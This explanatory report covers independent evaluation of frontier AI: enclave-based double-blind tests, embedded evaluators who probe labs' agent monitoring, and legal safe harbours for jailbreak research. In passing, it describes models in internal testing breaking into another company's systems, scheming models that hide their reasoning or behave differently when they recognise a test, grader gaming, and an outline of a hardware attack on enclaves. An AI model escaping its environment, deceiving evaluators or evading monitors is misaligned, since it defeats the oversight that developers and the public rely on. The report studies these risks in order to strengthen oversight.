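The first practical trial took place in 2024, when OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a small test that used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five questions from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's tests. They ran the enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

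The process of testing GPT-2 took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) emphasises that each party could approve or refuse every computation. But the evaluator could see the model's whole architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but a company would be unlikely to accept it for a commercial model.

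A trial with a closed model and private test questions followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate private set on harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions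 nor the model's answers.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge where the trial fell short of the design. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against the list of harmless functions. Outsiders could not reproduce every part of the operating system, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. The evaluators also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report. Because Google owned the model, hosted the machine and ran part of the system for checking the machine, the trial would not have given much reassurance to an evaluator who seriously suspected Google of reading its questions.

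The trial also did not test the larger claim, that outsiders can study a model deeply without having a copy of it. The evaluators sent questions and graded answers, which is black-box testing. The model was small enough to fit on a single chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues list multi-chip models as the next step. The trial does show that two organisations were willing to put valuable secrets into the same sealed machine. Medical researchers can now do something similar. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes a platform for testing medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

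### Studying a model's internals inside the enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a system for the deeper tests. It argues that evaluators need to see a model's internal computations to find hidden abilities, or dangerous knowledge that the developer tried and failed to remove, but that developers refuse this access because they fear for their trade secrets. The proposed system is built on a secure enclave. Above the enclave is an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", a standard set of commands that gives evaluators useful signals from inside the model without revealing its parameters. A controlled exit limits what leaves the enclave.

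An example shows why the system needs both of the upper parts. Suppose a model represents each token, at each layer, as 10,000 numbers of two bytes each. One token at one layer then produces 20 kilobytes of activations. If the exit let out 10 megabytes a day, an evaluator could take out only 500 of these sets of activations daily, which is far too few for most research. The evaluator would therefore have to do the analysis inside. It might train a small detector to recognise when the model is holding back an ability, run the detector on thousands of conversations, and take out only the scores.

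The proposal includes a formal threat model, which sets out who might attack the system and how, and an analysis of the risks that remain. It also describes three ways to deploy the system, which divide trust differently between the parties, in the hope that more developers will accept one of them. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for use, while the interface is "a concrete design that requires implementation and empirical validation". The overhead of the whole system has not been measured. The figure of less than 5% covers the enclave's encryption but not the recording and analysis of activations.

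Other methods protect one side better than the other. With a remote white-box interface, the developer runs the evaluator's analysis code, much as Shevlane suggested. OpenMined proposed one in 2023, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer had to read and approve all the code and would therefore learn how the test worked.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. It doesn't depend on a chip maker, but producing one usually takes far more computing than running the model. The versions Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

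The two sides could instead give all their files to a third party they both trust. *TRUCE* (2024) compares this with a design in which both sides encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them. Using a trusted third party requires no special hardware, but Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

### How much could leak through the exit

Limits on what leaves the enclave work very well for the weights, because the file is so large. If a model has N parameters stored at b bits each, and the exit lets out C bytes a day, copying the weights takes

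T = (N × b / 8) / C days.

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte. If outgoing data is capped at 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need 100,000 days, or about 274 years, to copy it. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would cut this to 137 years. The cap has to cover all accounts together, since ten accomplices with separate allowances could copy the 8-bit version in about 27 years.

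The same cap does little to protect short pieces of information. Ten megabytes is more than 1.5 million English words, so a 20-page description of how the company trained the model would use about 1% of one day's allowance. A password or encryption key would take a few dozen bytes. As Charnock and colleagues warned, output probabilities can also reveal design details.

The calculation also doesn't cover distillation, which needs only the model's answers. At about four bytes per token, 10 megabytes a day is about 2.5 million tokens, or 50 million over a test of 20 business days. That is too little to reproduce a leading model, but it might be enough to teach a smaller one a narrow skill. In Google's trial, AVERI received the model's full answers, and its staff graded them.

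The sandbox could release much less information if it returned only a score from each run. A whole-number score between 0 and 100 carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. A dishonest evaluator could still write scoring code that hid part of a secret in each score, but it would need at least 39 runs to extract a 256-bit key, and the developer might notice this when it read the code. However, honest evaluators could no longer read the model's answers, so they might not discover, for example, that it had failed a task because of a broken tool.

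Evaluators can't rely on a cap on outgoing data, because the data they need to keep secret is so small. Three hundred test problems at three kilobytes each come to less than one megabyte, so the whole benchmark could reach the developer within a tenth of the daily allowance. Evaluators depend instead on a rule that the developer's code can send nothing out, which Google and AVERI could not fully enforce in their trial.

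### What both sides still have to trust

An enclave reduces how much the two sides must trust each other, but both must trust its manufacturer. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so users must rely on the manufacturer's claims about them. If someone steals the chip's secret numbers, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, attestation can no longer be trusted. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break the enclave's guarantees.

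There is evidence that this is too optimistic. Researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology devised an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory, records the traffic, and uses the recording to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. With the stolen attestation keys, the attacker can run AI work on an Nvidia chip without any of the protections. In the researchers' demonstrations, the chips still passed the attestation checks.

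The attack needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the data centre. Google's trial used Intel's enclave technology with an Nvidia H100, in Google's own data centre. Nobody has suggested Google tampered with anything, but an evaluator who wants protection from a developer should probably not use a machine in that developer's building. A neutral host would help, although the developer would then have to trust the host with its weights.

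*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the use of enclaves in evaluations as moderately feasible within one to four years. It described their resistance to attack as unclear and said that new chips might be needed. This assessment is more cautious than the ICML proposal's, though treaty inspectors also have to worry about a hostile government with plenty of time and equipment.

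Ordinary programming mistakes can also break an enclave. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a WhatsApp feature that uses enclaves to keep messages private during AI processing. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint of the software. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the enclave load malicious code, and the fingerprint would still have matched. The audit led to fixes, but a small nonprofit could not easily pay for an audit like this before each evaluation.

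When many chips work on one model, they constantly exchange data, and the timing of the exchanges may reveal how the developer built the model even if nobody can read the data. Security researchers call this a side channel. The 2024 pilot left it as a question for later work, and the 2026 trial avoided it by using one chip.

Attestation also leaves some doubt about which model the evaluators tested. The attestation report identifies the software, but the weights are loaded separately as data, so a developer could upload a better-behaved version than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies may have an incentive to do this. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, and say that cryptography might eventually prove that the tested and released versions match. A developer could start by publishing a hash of the weights, but outsiders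 would still need proof that the computers serving its customers were using them.

If an evaluator tests a version with safeguards off and keeps the questions and answers secret, the developer can't tell whether someone on the team is getting help with a real attack. Hurel and colleagues' framework relies partly on logging and reviewing sessions, which conflicts with this secrecy. A program inside the enclave could look for suspicious requests and report only a warning, but both sides would have to agree on that program and trust it too.

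### The developer still has to agree

Even a perfect enclave would not give anyone a right to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access to the strongest models "remains dependent on developer discretion" and is often limited to black-box queries. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the developer decides which model to upload and must approve the code before the test can start.

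Sealed computing makes some refusals harder to justify. A company that has turned evaluators away because its weights might leak would have to explain why an enclave isn't good enough and, since August 2026, why it can't do what Google has done. For now, it could fairly answer that nobody has yet shown that the method works for white-box tests or for a model spread across hundreds of chips.

Trask and colleagues report that computing costs are no longer the main obstacle and that most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review. They hope that standard tools will eventually make checking an enclave as simple as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser. Until then, every new evaluator must negotiate with the developer, and a reluctant developer can prolong the negotiations until the model is on sale.

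## The case for placing evaluators inside the company

An enclave can protect a model and a set of test questions, but the developer still chooses which model goes in. Evaluators usually receive one that is nearly ready for sale, and some of the danger comes earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in internal testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The public had no access to those versions, so a check just before release would have come too late. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared this to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.

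Companies also use their newest models to build the next ones. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. A misaligned model doing this work could alter experimental results or hide inconvenient ones. Whether the company stopped it would depend on what the model can access, who reads its logs and how quickly they act. An outside team with an API account can't see any of that. A text from Senator Banks's office (2026) notes that testing before release is enough for most products, but that oversight of AI also has to cover models that a company doesn't release.

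The proposed remedy is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators work in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them something like an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such a team on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised evaluators employee-like access.

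### What training can hide

On 29 September Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, July 2026) gives the longer argument, which concerns scheming.

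A scheming model escapes detection in the final checkpoint only if it times its actions well enough to never do anything blatant while its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning is too unclear for anyone to form a good idea of how it would act in other circumstances. If either condition fails, testers can find solid evidence of what the model is pursuing. Testing only the final checkpoint assumes that at least one will fail. Apollo Research worries that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and stop showing them by the end.

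Suppose a model writes about how to please its grader in 20% of its answers halfway through training, but in only 2% by the end. Training may have stopped the model from thinking about how to please its grader, or it may have taught the model not to write those thoughts down. The final checkpoint looks the same in both cases, and only someone who saw earlier checkpoints would know to investigate.

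Large swings of this kind do happen. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements of OpenAI's o3 during a phase of reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to improve its abilities. The rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. This matters in itself because a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could appear harmless in the test and behave differently afterwards, as Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May. But o3's remarks became more visible over that phase, so the example doesn't show a warning sign becoming hidden. Apollo Research concedes that nobody has yet seen a true schemer emerge in practice, so it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access.

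The proposal is to widen access in stages. At first, evaluators would work only with intermediate checkpoints, either sending tests for the developer to run or querying the checkpoints directly. Querying is better because evaluators can follow up on an odd answer.

Next they would look at the training data, practice tasks and reward signals. These could show whether one faulty dataset had taught the model to game its grader, which is probably easy to fix, or whether hundreds of tasks had each contributed a little to the habit. Apollo Research expects the developer's own staff to feel pressure to settle on the first explanation.

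Finally, the developer would share a log of what went wrong during training and what it did in response. Each fix might be reasonable on its own, but a developer who responds to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning, and does so often enough, ends up doing much the same as training the model to hide its thoughts.

Evaluators can do the first stage of testing from outside the company. A developer can offer early checkpoints through the same kind of API it uses for finished models, and the tests can run alongside training without delaying a release. The case for embedding evaluators begins with the training data and the developer's decisions, which are hard to interpret without help from the people who made them. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to spot during training, but it thinks a plausible chance is reason enough to start. It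 also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers agreeing to them.

### How an embedded assessment would work

Charnock and colleagues list five benefits. The first is that evaluators could see more at less risk, because they would use the company's machines on its premises and would not have to log in over the internet. European Central Bank inspectors already work this way, in a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems.

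Second, evaluators could examine risks that depend on the company's live systems and habits. A developer could build a copy of its monitoring system for outsiders, but the outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, which changes all the time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Working on the real system removes at least part of that problem.

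The assessments could also go deeper, since an evaluator with a surprising result could ask the engineer responsible in person. Evaluators might find weaknesses before they cause an incident, and if one happened anyway, an investigation could start sooner because the contracts and accounts would already exist. Developers would benefit too, because incidents can disrupt their work. OpenAI temporarily slowed model development after the Hugging Face incident and reported major setbacks to its research.

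Remote evaluators can also ask questions and interview staff, though less easily, so some of these benefits come from better access in general. The second benefit is the hardest to get without placing evaluators inside the company.

Seven design questions then need answers, and Charnock and colleagues recommend one for each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment during training and use | At least all three |
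| Where do they get information? | Internal systems; staff; documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | If continuous work isn't yet possible, on a schedule and after set events |
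| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No set route; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board; later, government in grave cases that the company has failed to resolve |

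The timing of evaluators' visits can give the developer more or less control. If the company chooses the time, it may choose one when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to tidy up beforehand. Triggering reviews by agreed events, such as a jump in a model's abilities, puts scarce evaluators where they are most useful, but often only the developer can see that the event has happened. Unannounced visits best show how the company normally works, and inspectors of drug factories and British food businesses use them. They might be difficult at an AI company, though, because it would need time to vet the visitors and issue laptops.

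Continuous work avoids most of these problems, but evaluators who spend a year among the same colleagues may start to go easy on them. The evaluators' employer could rotate its staff, though it would then lose what they had learned about the company. Where rotation isn't practical, Charnock and colleagues suggest that people from the evaluators' organisation who work elsewhere should review the findings from time to time.

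Each source of information also has its own drawbacks. Evaluators who attack a live monitoring system may set off false alarms, so the developer would have to label their traffic. Employees may watch what they say or move sensitive discussions to a channel the evaluators can't read. Documents are easier to control, but the developer's lawyers may want to review them first, which takes time. Using all three sources lets evaluators compare written policy with what the engineers do.

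The last row of the table is the least settled. A senior employee may play down a finding that would be expensive to fix, so Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved concerns to reach the board or an equivalent body. They want the worst cases to go to government next, but acknowledge that developers may refuse such a clause while the assessments are voluntary. They also want individual evaluators to keep their rights to report wrongdoing to the authorities, whatever the confidentiality agreement says.

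### Two trials of monitoring

METR ran the first embedded assessment in March 2026 and used the results in the four-company report on internal agents. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The researcher found several previously unidentified weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours.

METR wrote that a weakness of this kind would have been far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. That is the best evidence so far for embedding, since questioning a finished model would not have revealed the weakness. The trial was small, however. In its public account, METR doesn't mention any test of what happens after the monitor raises an alarm, or any formal recourse for the evaluator if Anthropic had declined to make repairs. METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans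 for a follow-up.

The second trial, at OpenAI, ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, according to Reuters, and gained access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They too found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the trial, and the findings describe it as it stood on or before 21 July.

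OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose what it had removed. The nonprofits expect more openness in future. This arrangement protected OpenAI's secrets well, but outsiders learned rather little, even though the access was deeper than usual.

Three people working for about three weeks each found problems that two well-funded companies had missed, which suggests that such assessments are worthwhile. It is less clear how many problems remain. Neither trial included a second team working remotely on the same system, so nobody knows how much of the success came from being in the building and how much from having the code. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial that had covered the agents' security controls and permissions. OpenAI has since signed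 agreements with four assessors, including one for a team of six from Apollo Research for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the access narrower than Altman promised.

### The evaluators' conditions

The promises from Amodei and Altman, and supportive remarks from other company leaders, led evaluators to say what they would need. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want every frontier company to embed evaluators, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

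1. Evaluators are independent and control the text of their reports. No AI company owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them describe where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Redaction has a time limit and covers only matters such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
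4. Companies don't retaliate, for instance with lawsuits, against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, and funding continues in such cases.
5. Evaluators get the access of a senior employee who does comparable risk work, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and can talk to relevant staff one-to-one.

The fourth condition is probably the hardest to arrange. A contract can rule out a lawsuit, but a nonprofit that depends on one company's money has good reason to worry about its next grant, and no contract with that company can fully remove that worry. The money would have to come from elsewhere or arrive before the work begins.

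The trial at OpenAI falls short of what the letter asks on publication, although it ended five weeks before the letter appeared. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The letter's first condition seems to exclude such a partner. The signatories call their list incomplete and say that embedding should complement public transparency and wider access for independent researchers. They don't want companies to use the presence of a few trusted evaluators as a reason to refuse access to everyone else.

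### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sees the idea as barely disguised borrowing from nuclear safety, where inspectors work full-time at the plant. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

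The working practices of these industries suit AI companies well, and AI companies could adopt them now. These industries give outsiders access to secrets by using secure rooms, escorts, restricted accounts and a written scope for each inspection. Nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and financial auditors also have rules on rotation or on taking jobs at companies they have examined. For example, certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

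Evaluators inside AI companies lack the legal authority of bank examiners and nuclear inspectors. Federal law gives those inspectors a right of entry, so a bank can't send its examiners home because it dislikes their questions. An AI evaluator works under a contract, and the company helped set all its terms. NPR reports that evaluators have no uniform set of rules and are the weaker party in a lopsided relationship. Bank examiners can also cite regulations that a bank has broken. An evaluator who thinks an AI company monitors too little of its agents' work can, for the most part, cite only the company's own policies and a professional opinion.

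The International Atomic Energy Agency is a closer match. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. A country must approve each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets, and may have its officials accompany them. The inspectors keep to agreed points within a site. METR and Redwood Research accepted similar terms at OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, a country under an inspection agreement must still allow an inspection if it rejects a particular inspector.

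Small size alone doesn't rule out an effective team of embedded evaluators, though it is a common objection. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures built up over decades, but two resident inspectors can be enough at a nuclear reactor. Those two have a federal agency behind them and a plant that changes slowly. AI developers keep changing their models, their monitoring and the tools their agents can use, so a finding from March may be out of date by June.

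Bak-Coleman also has doubts about who the evaluators are. Many of the Forum's members, he writes, grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, and they share people with one another and with the industry. His example is Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties don't show that anyone has softened a finding, but they weaken the comparison with bank examiners, whose salaries and career rules don't depend on the goodwill of a small circle of funders. Charnock and colleagues reply that so few people have the right expertise that excluding everyone with a past connection would be impractical, and they rely mainly on disclosure and careful handling of conflicts. That seems right for now, but it requires readers to trust a small field to police itself.

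### Secrets, staff time and six evaluators

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, Reuters reported in October. A cap on outgoing data helps, much as it does in an enclave. According to Apollo Research, a cap can protect training data and transcripts, which are valuable only in bulk, but companies have to rely mostly on confidentiality agreements to protect an algorithm or a design choice.

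Charnock and colleagues would add vetting, checks on notes that leave the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They observe that an ordinary employee may be able to move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under these rules could be the smaller risk in some respects. This is a fair point, though a waiting period does nothing about evaluators who assess several companies in turn. The risk of leaks is a serious reason to go slowly with training data, but a weak reason to refuse an assessment of monitoring, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both now hosted.

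Developers may also fear what evaluators will find. A court can demand an assessor's records, as when a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues think that developers largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would give no assurance. But they consider it unfair that, while assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on legal risk that its less careful competitors avoid.

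The staff time required looks manageable. The developer has to vet people, issue equipment and supervise visits, but it already does most of this for new employees. The arrangement may be harder on the evaluators. Few organisations can do this work, and those that can may have to take people off the tests they now run before each release, which could leave some models with less outside testing. Apollo Research also doubts that evaluators will benefit the developer in return by finding bugs in its training. Developers already look hard for the faults that hurt their products, and outsiders are most useful where the developer has less to gain.

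METR has six people with employee-level access at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag. He would rather have the six than nobody, but he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He compares the result to security audits in which two people find real faults, but only in the few areas they had time to reach.

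A rough estimate suggests that six people could cover all the subjects in time for a quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues divide their three areas into eight subjects, such as how much agent activity the monitors cover. METR's researcher at Anthropic got through most of two subjects in about 15 working days. At that rate, one person would need 60 working days to cover all eight once, and a team of six would need ten. The true figure is surely much higher, because the work on alignment calls for experiments and for expertise close to that of the company's senior researchers. Even if the work took five times as long, the team could cover all eight subjects in about ten weeks.

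That would give one look at each subject per quarter, while the company changes its systems far more often. It would not show that the company as a whole is safe, and Krell is right that what nobody reviewed seldom appears in press releases. The evaluators can list the systems they didn't reach if their contract allows it. Krell's own test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

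## The case for testing that does not need the developer's consent

Even an evaluator who works at the developer's offices is under a contract that the company can decline to renew. Critics think this makes real independence impossible, however much access the evaluator has. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that society needs assessments from people without commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

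Developers seldom have to refuse access, because they can offer terms that make good testing impossible. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators would gain bargaining power only through legal mandates.

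When testing requires a company's consent, the company can decide which findings are possible. Those findings can still be true. They can also be unwelcome, and METR published uncomfortable conclusions about four companies that had all agreed to take part. Critics have suggested protecting people who test released products without permission, letting a neutral body decide who gets access, and writing a right to test into law.

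### Protecting uninvited testers

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but the terms of service often forbid the most useful tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. A company could sue a researcher or close their account without explanation.

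"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, made the most. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had investigated whether the system plagiarised existing images. The suspensions cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people opening new accounts.

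The legal risk in the United States comes mainly from two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted work. It is uncertain how far either law applies to jailbreaks. In its motion to dismiss the New York Times's lawsuit, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

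Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue good-faith researchers, would waive the terms that forbid their work, and would speak up for them if someone else sued. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend such researchers, and would restore their accounts if it did so by mistake.

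In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that companies not make this decision, since a company could otherwise withdraw protection from researchers who embarrassed it. Under their proposal, a researcher who ended up in court would have to justify what they had done. They argue that this would give criminals no new protection, because anyone who broke the rules would lose it.

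That answer works better for lawsuits, which come after the event, than for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking for nerve-agent recipes has to decide at once whether to cut them off. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company that wanted to keep this decision to itself could instead run an open appeals process.

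The evidence that fear stops research is thin. Much of it comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that this leaves out people too worried to start. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said real examples of research stopped by fear would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection.

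### What companies have adopted

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour in March 2024. OpenAI had already read a draft of the proposal and extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty programme for safety flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private campaigns on some of them. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to join the biology campaign, according to OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty*.

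In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against good-faith security researchers. But what counts as good faith is left to Anthropic's "sole determination", and the policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. The company invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but the promise does not clearly protect those who do. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but only to participants it has accepted.

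These bounties pay for useful work, but the private ones are another kind of developer-granted access, because the company picks the participants and the questions they work on. The researcher access programmes are similar. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, typically about $1,000, and notes that the standard usage policies still apply. A researcher could run out of credit, or lose their account for doing the research.

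The security company HackerOne has published a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that any of its customers can adopt. A customer that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith AI researchers and exempts them from terms that would interfere with their work, but doesn't expressly promise to keep their accounts open. HackerOne's launch announcement in January 2026 named no AI developer that had adopted the statement (HackerOne, 2026).

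The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist advice isn't looking for a security hole.

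Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Changes since then are welcome but narrower than what Longpre and colleagues proposed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection from lawsuits and account suspensions for researchers who can show they followed the rules. Companies could promise much the same in their contracts now.

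### Sending a flaw report to everyone who needs it

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to know whom to tell, and the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), led by Longpre, discusses this problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a system in which researchers report flaws on a standard form and a coordination centre forwards each report to organisations that subscribe to the relevant labels. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to any report involving cybersecurity.

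In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a working reporting system. They first compared 12 existing systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another 53. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw.

Their own form starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Researchers who answer yes to the last question get separate guidance, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Everyone else can finish the form by answering as few as six questions. The system then writes a machine-readable report, and the researcher chooses which developers, agencies and databases receive it.

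OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the flaw-reporting form, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. However, the form does not oblige anyone to fix a flaw, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### A gatekeeper the developer doesn't control

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, proposed that policymakers create an "independently mediated" access programme for researchers, which would take the decision about access away from the company. With support from the Mozilla Foundation, they examined six developers and interviewed researchers. They found that developers control who gets access, which allows them to favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. Most of their recommendations are for companies,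 and include cheaper access and better appeals.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers a model for this. Under it, a national regulator vets researchers and then asks a very large platform to give them data for work on systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen note that two nonprofits have used the Act to request data about Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. In the United States, the University of Michigan has mediated researchers' access to Meta's social media data, and Longpre and colleagues suggested a similar role for the National AI Research Resource, a publicly funded programme.

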